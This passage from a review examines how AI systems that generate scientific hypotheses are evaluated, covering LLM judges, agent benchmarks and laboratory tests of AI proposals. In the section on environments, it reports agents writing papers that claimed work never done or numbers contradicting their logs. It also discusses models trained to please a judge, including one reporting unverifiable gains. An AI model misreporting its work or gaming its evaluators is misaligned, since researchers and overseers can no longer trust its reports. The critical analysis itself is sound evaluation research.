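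In their main text, Zhong and colleagues attribute the low biomedical figure to "interdisciplinary noise", but in an appendix they say they have not isolated the cause. Small samples probably contributed. Splitting the 1,500 comparisons evenly would have given each model about 60 per field, but all 16 of the experts' win rates in biomedicine match fractions with denominators of 17 or less, such as 10/11 and 1/17. This suggests that most models had only about a dozen decisive comparisons there. The biomedical cases also did worst in the experts' check of the benchmark, with 80% meeting every criterion.

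The overall figure of 0.90 also needs some caution. In the sample the experts saw, they and the judge both ranked DeepSeek-V4-Pro last in biomedicine and in finance, but in the full test the same judge ranked it seventh of 16 entries in both fields. Because the experts and the judge evaluated the same pairs, any quirks in how those pairs were chosen could affect both rankings. The result shows that the judge can stand in for experts on a given set of comparisons, but it is weaker evidence that experts would endorse the full ranking.

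### Agreement on single hypotheses

A judge can rank systems exactly as experts do and still be no better than chance at choosing between two hypotheses. Suppose systems A and B each write a hypothesis for 100 problems, and an expert and a judge choose the better one for each problem. If the expert and the judge each choose A's hypothesis 60 times, they both rank A above B, but they may have made the same choice on only 50 of the 100 problems.

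| | Judge prefers A's | Judge prefers B's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert prefers A's | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Expert prefers B's | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The expert and the judge both favor A by 60 to 40, so they rank the two systems the same way. But they choose the same hypothesis in only 36 + 16 = 52 of the 100 pairs, which is the agreement we would expect if the judge ignored the content and chose A at random 60% of the time. This might happen if the judge favors A's writing style. Its choices would be good enough to show which system experts prefer, but they wouldn't help a chemist decide which hypothesis to test.

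HypoArena's two LLM judges agreed on only 66.3% of single comparisons, but changing the judge moved an entry by an average of just 1.17 places in the ranking. Errors on single comparisons partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons.

This explains much of the apparent conflict in the literature. HypoArena's 0.90 measures agreement on a ranking of systems, while the survey of preprint authors compared ratings of single hypotheses and found no judge whose ratings correlated above 0.35 with the authors' ratings.

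Three other studies from 2026 tested judges on single items, though none used hypotheses in the strict sense. In *InsightPro*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three experts score AI research ideas. This is a different group from those behind HypoBench and ResearchBench. Artiles and colleagues recruited people with graduate degrees to compare the research reports described above. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write research proposals and asked two annotators to check the LLM judges that scored them.

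| Study | What people and the judge evaluated | Sample | Judge with people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Ranking of 16 models | 1,500 comparisons | Tau 0.90 | – |
| Liu and colleagues, *InsightPro* | Scores for single ideas | 72 ideas, 3 experts | Correlation 0.59 | Correlation 0.57 |
| Artiles and colleagues | Choice between two reports | 10 pairs, 50 people | 68% | 58% |
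| Kargupta and colleagues, impact | Choice between two proposals | 60 judgments, 2 people | 77% | 80% of 15 |
| Kargupta and colleagues, originality | Choice between two proposals | 60 judgments, 2 people | 72% | 87% of 15 |

In the *InsightPro* test, GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another, and weaker judges did worse, down to 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B. Better judges may therefore explain part of the difference from the survey, which used older models. The survey respondents were also rating hypotheses about their own papers, and knew things about those papers that no judge could. But with 72 ideas, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.59 runs from roughly 0.42 to 0.72. The ideas came from six systems and kept their original formats. If the experts and the judge both liked one system's format, the correlation across individual ideas would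 rise even if they disagreed about which of that system's ideas were best.

The other two samples are smaller still. The judge that Artiles and colleagues tested agreed with the majority on 8 of 10 pairs of reports, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eighteen. In the Night Science study, the annotators agreed on originality for 13 of 15 proposals (87%), so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 96%.

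Some of the Night Science comparisons were probably also easy. They compared proposals from three models with references based on funded projects, and the LLM judges almost never preferred the proposals from two of those models, an untrained Qwen model and GPT-4.1. When one proposal is obviously better, a judge can agree with people even if it can't make the close calls that matter in practice.

### What judges reward besides quality

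LLM judges can strongly prefer whichever answer comes first, a bias that caused most of the sampled ranking errors in *ResearchBench*. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked LLMs which of two papers had more citations, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right paper in both orders. Random guessing would score 25%, and a model that always chose the first paper would score 0%. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 5.3%, so it was probably choosing almost entirely by position. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6%. HypoArena swaps the order and averages the results, which removes the advantage of coming first, but a judge that looks only at position then produces only ties.

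Judges also reward detail. *InsightPro* tested this by expanding short descriptions of ideas into longer plans while keeping the core idea fixed. For ideas that several agents had developed together, GPT-6 Astra's average soundness rating rose from 3.93 to 4.28 out of 5 and its quality rating rose from 82.1 to 85.2 out of 100, while its ratings for contribution and importance fell slightly. Liu and colleagues conclude that soundness and quality scores mostly measure how fully an idea is written out. Some of the rise may be deserved, because a plan that states its assumptions is easier to check and the longer versions drew on additional reading. But a benchmark that compares one system's paragraph with another's five pages would partly measure length.

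A judge may also prefer its own text. In the Night Science study, GPT-5.1 reconstructed the reference proposals from public records of funded projects and judged whether each new proposal was more original than the reference. In *InsightPro*, GPT-6 Astra generated all 72 ideas in the comparison with experts, so that test can't show whether Astra favors its own ideas over those of other models. HypoArena avoids the most direct form of this problem because neither of its judges is among the models being compared.

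### Training a model to please a judge

Developers can train a judge on past preferences instead of instructing a general-purpose LLM. The survey of preprint authors produced one such model. Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaReward*, trained another on 19,670 pairs of research ideas that an automated pipeline assembled, and found that the model helped pick the best of several candidate ideas. They also built a test of 3,056 preferences, which they update twice a year.

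Tong and colleagues used citations instead of expert opinions. Each of their 720,341 training pairs contains two papers from the same field and period, one with many more citations than the other. The best trained judge chose the more cited paper 82.7% of the time and predicted which of two conference submissions had the higher review score 88.5% of the time. This is evidence that the judge learned what researchers reward, but its judgments share the problems of citations, which partly follow fashion.

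A trained judge's scores can serve as the reward for training an idea generator with reinforcement learning. Tong and colleagues did this with a 30-billion-parameter model, and a panel of three other LLMs preferred its ideas to those of the original model 81.5% of the time. When they used a judge without citation training, the figure was 73.0%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on that training. The model may have learned to write better proposals or to write what LLM judges like.

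The same question applies to the Night Science results. Training against scores from GPT-4.1 raised an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on originality against the references from 2.5% to 56.3%, as judged by GPT-5.1. A variant that also received rewards for its intermediate steps reached 61.6%. In the example Kargupta and colleagues examine, this variant made the interesting proposal that virtual teachers make deliberate mistakes for students to catch. It also reported improvements in learning that nobody could verify, including one of 3.5 standard deviations. A single example doesn't show how often this happens, but a comparison based only on originality gives no reason to penalize it.

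A judge's agreement with experts before a system is trained is weak evidence that they will agree afterward, because training rewards whatever raises the score, even where the judge is wrong. If longer proposals get higher marks for soundness, a system trained on those marks will learn to write longer proposals. Using different LLMs for training and evaluation, as Tong and colleagues did, helps only as far as the LLMs have different weaknesses. Experts could check this better by comparing new proposals from the system before and after training, without knowing which are which. Even experts can be wrong about which proposals would work, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested their system's ideas by experiment.

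## Environments in which an agent can run experiments

An agent that can run experiments can test its hypotheses and revise them. For example, if burning off the deposits in a simulated reactor doesn't restore a catalyst's activity, the agent should reject blocked sites as the explanation and consider whether the catalyst's particles have fused. An LLM judge can assess which of two written hypotheses looks better, but not which would survive a test. A benchmark that collects one written answer scores only the first guess, so an agent that guesses well and never checks would beat one that starts badly and corrects itself after one experiment, though a laboratory might prefer the second.

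Few benchmarks cover the whole cycle of proposing, testing and revising. *InquiTree* divides research into four stages: choosing what to investigate, designing a study, carrying it out and analyzing the result. Only one of the 13 other benchmarks it compares covers all four. IdeaBench covers only the first, and ten begin after someone else has designed the study.

### What an environment has to fix

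Two agents' scores are comparable only if their environments match in several respects. The catalyst task shows what can go wrong when they differ.

| What to fix | What happens if it varies |
|---|---|
| Tools | One agent's simulated reactor can model fused particles and another's cannot |
| Data | One agent starts with a run over a cleaned catalyst, which almost gives the answer |
| Literature snapshot | An agent tested a year later finds a new paper that reports the cause |
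| Budget | One agent can afford a hundred experiments and another only ten |
| Log | Nobody can check whether an agent ran the experiments it describes |
| Interface | Developers have to rewrite an agent for each benchmark, and some rewrite it better than others |

Logs matter because agents often misreport their work. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) gave agents a published paper and an idea for a follow-up that scientists at US national laboratories had not yet published, and asked them to write the follow-up paper. Nine agents produced 135 papers, and none met all the conditions the scientists had set. Of the 135, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. A judge who read only the finished papers would probably have missed many of these failures.

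### Simulated worlds

DiscoveryWorld (Jansen, Côté and colleagues, 2024) is the only benchmark in the comparison that covers all four stages. It is a small simulated world, described to the agent in text, where the agent can move around, pick things up and use scientific instruments. It has eight themes, such as dating ancient objects and finding out why colonists on another planet fall ill. Each theme has three levels of difficulty and five variations of each, which makes 120 tasks. The answer changes between variations, so an agent can't succeed by remembering it.

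In one task, the agent has to tune a reactor that runs on crystals. It must discover that each crystal's resonance frequency depends on its density, according to the rule

$$\text{frequency} = 96 \times \text{density reading} + 102$$

An agent that measures a crystal's density as 5 should therefore set the reactor to 582. Jansen and colleagues score three things: whether the reactor works, how many of the expected steps the agent took, and whether it wrote the rule in its notes. An agent that finds the right setting by trial and error gets credit for the first but not the third. The second score is more questionable because it gives points for using every instrument on at least one crystal, so an agent that picked the right instrument immediately would lose points.

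The rule is an equation that describes a pattern without explaining it, like the forty-hour curve for the catalyst. The task about sick colonists is closer to hypothesis generation because the agent has to find a cause.

Agents can also fail in a simulated world for reasons unrelated to science, such as getting lost. Jansen and colleagues added ten kinds of simple test for everyday skills and let agents jump directly to objects and places, which helps separate poor navigation from poor reasoning. The agents they tried in 2024 struggled with most of the discovery tasks, but much stronger models have come out since.

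### Experiments that come from papers

Benchmark makers can also take experiments from published research. *ScienceAgentBench* has 102 tasks from 44 peer-reviewed papers, and nine experts checked the tasks. The agent writes code for an analysis, and evaluators can run it, which makes scoring more dependable than judging prose. But *InquiTree* points out that the goal usually comes with the task, so the agent works more like a technician than an investigator. *FIRE-Bench* instead supplies only the research question from a machine-learning paper, and the agent has to design the study and rediscover the finding.

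In *InquiTree*, an agent chooses studies but doesn't have to run them. An LLM, with human checks, turned neuroscience papers into trees of subtopics, studies and results. The agent proposes a subtopic and then a study in its own words. A program uses embeddings to compare each proposal with the subtopics or studies in the paper. If one is similar enough, the agent gets the paper's result. If none is, the agent gets a hint, and the fourth hint reveals the intended step.

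Checking each of an agent's steps against a published paper takes few resources and needs no simulator, but it steers the agent back to the paper when the agent proposes a sensible experiment that isn't in it. This is a form of scoring against a single reference, applied to every step instead of only the final answer.

To score conclusions, a judge gives each of the paper's conclusions 1 if the agent recovered it, 0.6 if the agent partly recovered it and 0 otherwise. The program then multiplies this by the share of the supporting results that the agent had seen, so an agent can't get full marks just by remembering the paper. If a conclusion rests on three results and the agent saw two of them, a fully correct statement earns 2/3 and a partly correct one earns 0.4. GPT-5 in its low-effort setting had the best score, 0.295, and also explored the most subtopics, 35%.

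The program can also return false results to test whether agents question them and repeat the study. In a separate test, models were shown only the false results and had to judge whether each was valid, and many were right about half the time. During the research task, the rate at which agents repeated a study after a false result could fall below that level. *InquiTree* describes this as an erosion of critical judgment over long tasks.

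The evidence for that is weak. Every statement in the separate test was false, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%, and there is no reason to treat 50% as chance. During the task, the agents also had to become suspicious without being prompted while choosing among three next steps. They repeated studies with false results far more often than studies with true ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent.

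### Shared tools and the cost of a score

Bragg and colleagues built AstaBench, a suite that puts different kinds of research task in one environment. They found that earlier suites lacked a common search tool and had interfaces that suited only certain agents, few tasks based on what users actually ask for, and too few baseline agents for comparison. Of the ten suites they compared with AstaBench, none supplied realistic tools under controlled conditions, and only three recorded costs.

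AstaBench gives every agent the same code notebook and the same search of scientific papers through a standard interface. Developers may still use their own tools, but the leaderboard labels agents that do. Bragg and colleagues' own agent, Asta v0, came first but used tools outside the standard set, so some of its lead may come from those tools.

A program calculates costs by recording how much text each model reads and writes and converting that amount to dollars with a fixed price list. Without a fixed list, an agent tested after a price cut would look cheaper than an identical one tested before it. When Bragg and colleagues update the list, they recalculate all earlier costs.

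The table shows five of the 2025 results. ReAct is a simple, general harness in which a model alternates between reasoning and using a tool.

| Agent | Average score | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Asta v0, with several models | 53.0% | $3.40 |
| GPT-5 in ReAct | 44.0% | $0.31 |
| o3 in ReAct | 39.4% | $0.16 |
| GPT-5 mini in ReAct | 31.6% | $0.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout in ReAct | 7.9% | $0.68 |

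Asta v0 cost eleven times as much as GPT-5 in ReAct and scored nine points higher. The cost column lets users decide whether the higher score is worth the extra money. A model with a low price per word, such as Llama 4 Scout, can still be expensive to use, because weak models often take more steps or get stuck in loops.

On DiscoveryBench, the component closest to hypothesis generation, Asta v0 scored 33.2% at 25 cents a problem, while o3 in ReAct scored 33.7% at 4 cents.

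An agent can complete most of the steps in a set of research projects and still finish almost none of the projects. On AstaBench's full research projects, the best agents completed about 70% of the steps, but the best agent finished every step in 5% of projects. If a project has ten steps and each succeeds independently 70% of the time, the chance of completing all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

### EurekaBench

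*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines open scientific problems with simulators that researchers use in their own work. Ten scientists helped choose 26 problems that people have only partly solved.

| Field | Problems | What the agent can experiment on |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience | 10 | A model of a roundworm's nervous system, or one that predicts human brain scans |
| Astrophysics | 7 | A library of finished galaxy simulations |
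| Plasma physics | 3 | Simulators of fusion reactors |
| Computer science | 3 | Open LLMs that the agent can retrain or alter |
| Geophysics | 2 | Equations for flowing ice, or a model of how rain and snow reach a river |
| Chemistry | 1 | A model of the energies of reacting molecules |

Each task starts with a puzzling observation. In one, several models of the same fusion reactor predict very different power outputs, and the agent has to explain why. It gets one H100 processor, four hours and up to 1,000 iterations. It must submit an explanation, a program that makes predictions from the explanation, and a log of its experiments.

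Geng and colleagues score three things. *Scientific constraints* are basic assumptions of the field that the mechanism must not contradict. *Predictive accuracy* measures how well the program predicts data the agent has not seen. *Scientific insights* are 306 yes-or-no questions about what follows from the mechanism. For the problem about Antarctic ice shelves, some are about why ice deforms differently when stretched than when squeezed. Two LLM judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, assess the constraints and the insights, and for the insights they can run further experiments in the simulator.

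The conditioned score combines all three:

$$S = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_{\text{PA}} + p_{\text{SI}}}{n_{\text{PA}} + n_{\text{SI}}} & \text{if the mechanism meets every constraint} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $n_{\text{PA}}$ is the number of prediction measures, each scored from 0 to 1, and $p_{\text{PA}}$ is the sum of their scores. $n_{\text{SI}}$ is the number of insight questions, and $p_{\text{SI}}$ is the number the judge answers yes to.

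Suppose the ice-shelf problem had three prediction measures, on which an agent scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and the first judge answered yes to four of the nine insight questions. Predictive accuracy would be 2.1/3 = 70% and the insight score 4/9 = 44%. If the mechanism met every constraint, the conditioned score would be

$$S = \frac{2.1 + 4}{3 + 9} \approx 51\%$$

If the second judge decided that the mechanism broke one constraint, that judge's score would be 0. The final score would be the average of the two judges' scores, or about 25%, so a disagreement over one constraint can halve the result.

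| Agent | Conditioned score | Predictive accuracy | Scientific insights | Problems with a failed constraint | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.8% | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 | $23.96 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.7% | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 | $24.62 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.3% | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 | $17.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.4% | 41.9% | 25.9% | 17 of 26 | $2.23 |
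| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.4% | 42.7% | 26.9% | 16 of 26 | $9.75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14.6% | 29.9% | 24.4% | 15 of 26 | $1.24 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.9% | 28.8% | 25.2% | 16 of 26 | $7.19 |
| Human scientists | 63.7% | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 | – |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 nearly matched the human scientists on prediction, but fell 40 and 27 points short on insight.

The weights in the conditioned score can be roughly estimated from the human row. The human mechanisms failed no constraints, so their score of 63.7% is a weighted average of their prediction score (48.8%) and insight score (69.7%), with weights of about 29% and 71%. With the same weights and no penalty for failed constraints, Claude Fable 5.1 would score about 44% and GPT-6 Astra about 35%. Failed constraints therefore lowered Claude Fable 5.1's score by about 14 points and GPT-6 Astra's by about 6, which explains why the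 two score so close together despite their different insight scores.

Predictive accuracy was a poor guide to insight. When Geng and colleagues compared pairs of agents on the same problem, the better predictor had the lower insight score 39.9% of the time, against 50% if the two were unrelated. Experts who read the logs found that agents often treated the task as a fitting exercise. One problem involves recovering 15 properties of a river's catchment from noisy records of its flow. Claude Fable 5.1 worked out that the records could not determine some of the properties, and that it should guess the middle of the permitted range for these because the score depended on the size of the error. This was good strategy and a correct observation about the data, but it gave no insight into the catchment.

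### What the human baseline measures

The insight gap is the most striking result in *EurekaBench*, but it doesn't compare people and agents on equal terms. The human score comes from the best mechanisms scientists have found so far, however long that took, while each agent had four hours.

The questions also favor the human scientists. Geng and colleagues drew them from insights in recent work by human scientists, open questions in the studies behind the problems, and suggestions from the experts who helped build the benchmark. For questions from the first source, the human mechanism has a large advantage, since each question exists only because that work led to the insight. The experts also selected problems on which people had already made progress. The human score of 69.7% shows that the questions go beyond what people have established, but it doesn't measure how far.

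When Geng and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 the insight questions in advance, the contribution of insights to its conditioned score rose by 32.5 points on the neuroscience problem and 15.8 points on the fusion problem. A general instruction to find a mechanism useful for future research raised it by 10.0 and 7.9 points, respectively. So some of the shortfall came from not knowing what the experts wanted to learn, rather than from being unable to learn it. Choosing good questions is part of science, but an agent that pursues a different good question gets no credit, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge.

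Scoring the three kinds of question separately would help explain the gap between the agents and the human mechanisms. If the agents did almost as well on the open questions and much worse on the rest, the gap would mostly reflect where the questions came from. The comparison between agents is more reliable, since they all faced the same questions under the same limits.

### How much the judges contribute

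Geng and colleagues do not report how often their two judges agreed. The correlation between insight scores and predictive accuracy (Kendall's tau) was 0.15 for both judges, but they could have said yes to different questions. They must have disagreed on some questions, because averaging their scores raised the correlation to 0.20, and averaging identical scores would have changed nothing. The rate of agreement on the 306 questions would be easy to calculate from the existing verdicts and much more informative.

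The experts thought some of the judges' assessments were too generous. A fusion expert ranked Claude Fable 5.1's work on the reactor problem above the other submissions they had read, but considered it closer to a master's student's work than a researcher's. Both judges are also among the seven models in the table, and each comes from the same company as one of the two leading agents.

An agent's score also depends partly on the judge's reasoning. In the main test, a judge uses the simulator to see what follows from the agent's mechanism. In a second test, the judge had no simulator and gave credit only for insights that the agent had stated and tested itself. The score of the leading agent, Claude Fable 5.1, fell from 42.4% to 22.7%. The second test also had stricter instructions, so access to the simulator doesn't account for the whole drop. Still, the agent had not clearly established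 on its own close to half of the insights credited to it in the main test.

### When the simulator does not fit the question

Six of the neuroscience problems use the same simulated roundworm, which, judging by the agents' logs, seems not to have always suited the task. One problem is about how the worm's nervous system switches between moving forward and reversing. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both reported that the simulated neurons didn't switch between these two states in their experiments. Other settings might have produced the switching, but an agent can't work out its mechanism from a simulation in which it doesn't happen.

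Another problem refers to signals for turning and steering. GPT-6 Astra reported that neither the task nor the simulator's documentation defined which neurons produced these signals, that it had asked for clarification, and that it had not established a mechanism. Claude Fable 5.1 chose the neurons itself. The expert review failed GPT-6 Astra for not testing the behavior and Claude Fable 5.1 for relying on an unjustified choice. If GPT-6 Astra described the task correctly, the low score is partly due to the environment.

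Geng and colleagues checked their chemistry model against published calculations and found that it generally favored the same reaction paths, though some energy barriers were off by several kilocalories per mole. Errors that large can greatly change predicted reaction rates. Even in an accurate simulator, an agent can discover only what the makers built in, so finding a cause that the simulator leaves out requires physical experiments.

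### Why groups rarely share environments

Each simulator is specific to a field, so a model of a roundworm doesn't help someone who studies catalysts, and building each one takes specialists. Geng and colleagues packaged every simulator with the software it needs and a command-line interface, so other groups could in principle run them all in the same way. This standardizes how an agent sends commands, but the experiments and scoring still differ for every problem.

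Computing costs are another obstacle. Running Claude Fable 5.1 once on all 26 problems costs about $620 ($23.96 per problem), plus up to 104 hours on an H100 and the cost of the judges. Repeating the run several times to measure how much the score varies would multiply that cost. A university group might be able to afford this for one benchmark but not for five.

Groups also handle web access differently. EurekaBench allows searches but blocks the studies behind each problem and sites that reproduce them. Models may still have been trained on those studies, since many date from 2025. SciConBench, which tests whether agents can draw correct conclusions from scientific evidence, runs them in a harness designed to keep them from finding the answers and adds new questions every month. The best agent reached a factual F1 of 0.337. An agent's score under one group's blocking rules is weak evidence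 of how it would do under another's.

The harness can matter more than any of these. It changed scores by at most eight points in MechHypoBench, but Bragg and colleagues found far larger effects. On tasks that involve running machine-learning experiments, GPT-5 scored 41.1% in ReAct and 3.6% in another general harness, Smolagents Coder. On complete research projects the order reversed, with 30.0% in ReAct and 62.8% in Smolagents Coder. So the best harness for a model can depend on the task.

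For EurekaBench, Geng and colleagues ran the Claude models in Claude Code, the GPT models in Codex and the two open-weight models in a third harness, OpenHands. The open-weight models came last, but the table can't show how much of that is due to OpenHands. Terminal-Bench-Science, a 2026 set of 70 tasks from researchers' own work, lists the harness beside every score. The top scorer, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, completed 30.0% of the tasks. Kimi K3 was also run in Claude Code, so the two models can be compared in the same harness.

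Ding and colleagues cite audits showing that reports on agent tests often don't specify the harness, the cost or the details others need to repeat the tests. Running each model in both its developer's harness and one simple shared harness would show how much of a score is due to the model. It would also roughly double the computing cost, which is probably why few groups do it.

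## Testing hypotheses by experiment

Some people argue that simulators, judges and literature searches cannot measure a hypothesis's value, because that value lies in what researchers learn by testing it. On this view, even a wrong hypothesis can be valuable. A chemist who wrongly suspects that a catalyst is slowing down because its particles have fused may examine it under a microscope and find that molecules are blocking it. A score given before that experiment would not have reflected the value of the chemist's hypothesis.

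The difficulty is that someone still has to choose which hypotheses to test, and has to do so by some cheaper standard.

### The case of modified RNA

In the 1990s the biochemist Katalin Karikó wanted to treat patients with messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for making proteins, and the immunologist Drew Weissman wanted to use it in vaccines. They found that immune cells released inflammatory signals in response to mRNA made in the laboratory, but mostly not in response to RNA from mammalian cells. Mammalian RNA carries many small chemical changes to its building blocks, so Karikó and Weissman hypothesized that these changes keep the immune system from reacting. When they gave immune cells RNA made with several of the changes, the inflammatory signals fell sharply.

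*Immunity* published their paper in 2005, after *Nature* had rejected it. Karikó has recalled that *Nature* considered it an incremental contribution. That judgment had some basis, since immunologists already knew that a similar chemical change makes DNA provoke a weaker immune response. The paper drew little attention for years, so a time-split test with a window of two or three years would probably also have given the hypothesis a low score. The Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines against COVID-19 both use modified mRNA, and Karikó and Weissman won a Nobel Prize in 2023.

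The case supports the claim that ratings can miss an important hypothesis, but it is weak evidence that wrong hypotheses are useful, because this one was right. The closest thing to a useful mistake was Karikó's hope that laboratory-made mRNA would work as a treatment without further changes. The mRNA caused inflammation, which led to the discovery. The experiment also settled less than the view suggests. It showed that the hypothesis was true in cultured cells, but how much it mattered became clear only 15 years later. People also retell this story because it ended well, while nobody keeps a list of the incremental-looking hypotheses that journals rejected and that led nowhere.

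### Laboratory tests of AI hypotheses

Several groups have now tested AI hypotheses in the laboratory. *Nature* published papers on two of the best-known systems on the same day in May 2026. Google's Co-Scientist, formerly called AI co-scientist, uses agents that generate hypotheses, criticize them and rank them in a tournament of paired comparisons (Google DeepMind, *Co-Scientist*, 2026). Robin, from the research organization FutureHouse, also analyzes the results of experiments and uses them to propose new hypotheses. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues had introduced it in the preprint *Robin* (2025).

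Two other studies are useful for comparison. Guan, Cui and colleagues tested Co-Scientist's proposals for treating liver scarring in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (2025). Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues asked GPT-4 for pairs of drugs that would work together against breast cancer cells in *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models* (2025). The figures for Co-Scientist's leukemia test come from *Eye on AI* (2026), an article by the American Association for Cancer Research.

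| Test | Number proposed | Who chose what to test | Held up | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukemia | Not given by AACR | A panel of 30 experts | 3 of 5 drugs | Not given by AACR |
| Co-Scientist, liver scarring | 3 biological targets | Researchers tested all three | 2 of 3 targets | 2 targets that a scientist chose, neither of which held up |
| Robin, first round | 30 candidates | An LLM judge ranked them and researchers took the top 5 | One highlighted, no total given | Cells that received only the solvent |
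| Robin, second round | Not given | Researchers tested 10 | One highlighted, no total given | Cells that received only the solvent |
| GPT-4, first round | 12 drug pairs | Researchers tested all 12 | 3 pairs | 2 pairs of standard cancer drugs |
| GPT-4, second round | 4 new drug pairs | Researchers tested all 4 | 3 pairs | A score of zero, meaning no gain over the better single drug |

The leukemia result is hard to interpret without knowing how many candidates Co-Scientist considered. Google DeepMind states that the system can explore thousands of research directions, so the five drugs may be a tiny share of what it considered. The result also measures Co-Scientist and 30 experts together, because the experts chose the five drugs. They might have done as well choosing from a list made without Co-Scientist.

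The liver study comes closest to a fair comparison between AI and human hypotheses. Guan and colleagues asked Co-Scientist about the role in liver scarring of epigenomic changes, which alter how cells use their genes without altering the genes. Co-Scientist suggested three drug targets, and one of the researchers chose two others from the literature. The team tested drugs against all five targets in organoids, which are clusters of liver cells grown in the laboratory. Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's targets blocked the scarring, but drugs against the researcher's targets did not.

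With five targets, this could easily be luck. If the two successes had been spread at random among the five targets, both would have fallen on Co-Scientist's list of three 30% of the time. Gary Peltz, the scientist who chose the rival targets, is also on Google DeepMind's list of key contributors to Co-Scientist, so the comparison was not independent. The success rate also depends on whether one counts targets or drugs. Two of Co-Scientist's three targets succeeded (67%), but the researchers tested three drugs against one of the successful targets, so four of the five drugs worked (80%).

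### What Robin found

Ghareeb and colleagues gave Robin the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a major cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping certain retinal cells clear away debris, then suggested existing drugs that might do this. An LLM judge ranked the first 30 candidates. Domain experts also ranked candidates, and an average of 7.25 of the judge's top ten were in the experts' top ten, more than twice what chance would produce. The experts were less consistent than the judge. When shown the same pair of candidates again, they made the same choice 61% of the time, compared with 88% for the judge.

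In the first round, a compound called Y-27632 made the cells take up more debris. Robin's second list included ripasudil, a glaucoma drug that acts on the same enzyme, and it worked better. Y-27632 was already known to help such cells, and Robin's literature search had found a paper showing this. The new hypothesis was that drugs of this kind could treat the dry form of the disease. The experiments tested only part of this hypothesis, because they measured debris uptake by cells in a dish. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

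*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, FutureHouse's announcement by Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, reports that the published version adds tests in human retinal cells and a second mechanism, which involves the cells' daily rhythm. It also gives the number of candidates tested in the first round as ten, while the preprint gives five. The preprint's methods section lists 21 compounds, which fits ten candidates in each round, with one candidate made up of two compounds. Robin's success rate therefore can't be calculated with confidence from these two accounts.

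The size of the effect is also uncertain. Robin's analysis agent found that ripasudil raised uptake 7.5-fold, while a human scientist who analyzed the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. A benchmark that required a doubling would have counted the drug as a success only under the first analysis.

### What counts as a success

Many drugs kill cancer cells in a dish at a high enough dose, so that result alone does not confirm a hypothesis. In the GPT-4 study, 12 of the 18 non-cancer drugs were toxic to the breast cancer cells. When Abdel-Rehim and colleagues left out the highest dose, the number fell to six. GPT-4 had chosen these drugs for use against the cells, so they are not a random sample, but the drop shows how much a success rate depends on the dose.

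*When AI Does Science*, a 2025 audit of an AI scientist called Kosmos, checked three of Kosmos's hypotheses about radiation biology against existing data and compared the genes Kosmos had picked with genes picked at random. A laboratory could make a similar comparison by adding randomly chosen drugs to each test. This would use up part of the budget, but without it the laboratory could not tell whether three successes in five was better than chance.

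The GPT-4 study was also unusual in that GPT-4 chose the controls. Three of its 12 drug pairs beat both control pairs of standard drugs, and nine beat the weaker control. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues concede that it might have been wiser to choose the controls themselves.

After the first round, the researchers gave GPT-4 a summary of the results, and three of its four new drug pairs had positive scores, compared with five of the first 12. The rise from 42% to 75% is weak evidence of learning, because with so few pairs a result at least that good would come up by chance more than a quarter of the time. Scores also varied a lot between repeated measurements. One pair scored 2.49 in the first round and 1.10 in the second, while the better pair of standard drugs had scored 1.02. The researchers retested three pairs, but not the one with the highest score, 4.83.

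GPT-4 gave a reason for every drug pair, and these reasons are better evidence than the RNA story that mistakes can be useful. It paired the diuretic furosemide with a drug for parasitic worms because furosemide reduces sodium reabsorption. That happens in the kidney and can hardly explain an effect on breast cells in a dish, but the pair still had a positive score. The experiment confirmed the prediction that the drugs would work together but did not test the explanation, which was probably wrong. Counting successes therefore often measures only predictions, and a system could do well even if its hypotheses, in the strict sense of explanations, were poor.

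### When researchers carried out human and AI ideas

The most careful comparison of human and AI proposals after testing is the 2025 follow-up study by Si and colleagues, in which the AI ideas were no longer more novel than the human ones. Each idea implied a testable claim that its method would work, though the ideas were not hypotheses in the strict sense.

Si and colleagues registered the design in advance. They recruited 66 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from their preferred topics, without revealing who or what had written it. Participants had three months to turn the idea into a short paper. Of the 66, 43 finished, and only one of the others stopped because of the idea itself, which was too vague to carry out. The papers received 181 reviews from 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from.

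| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

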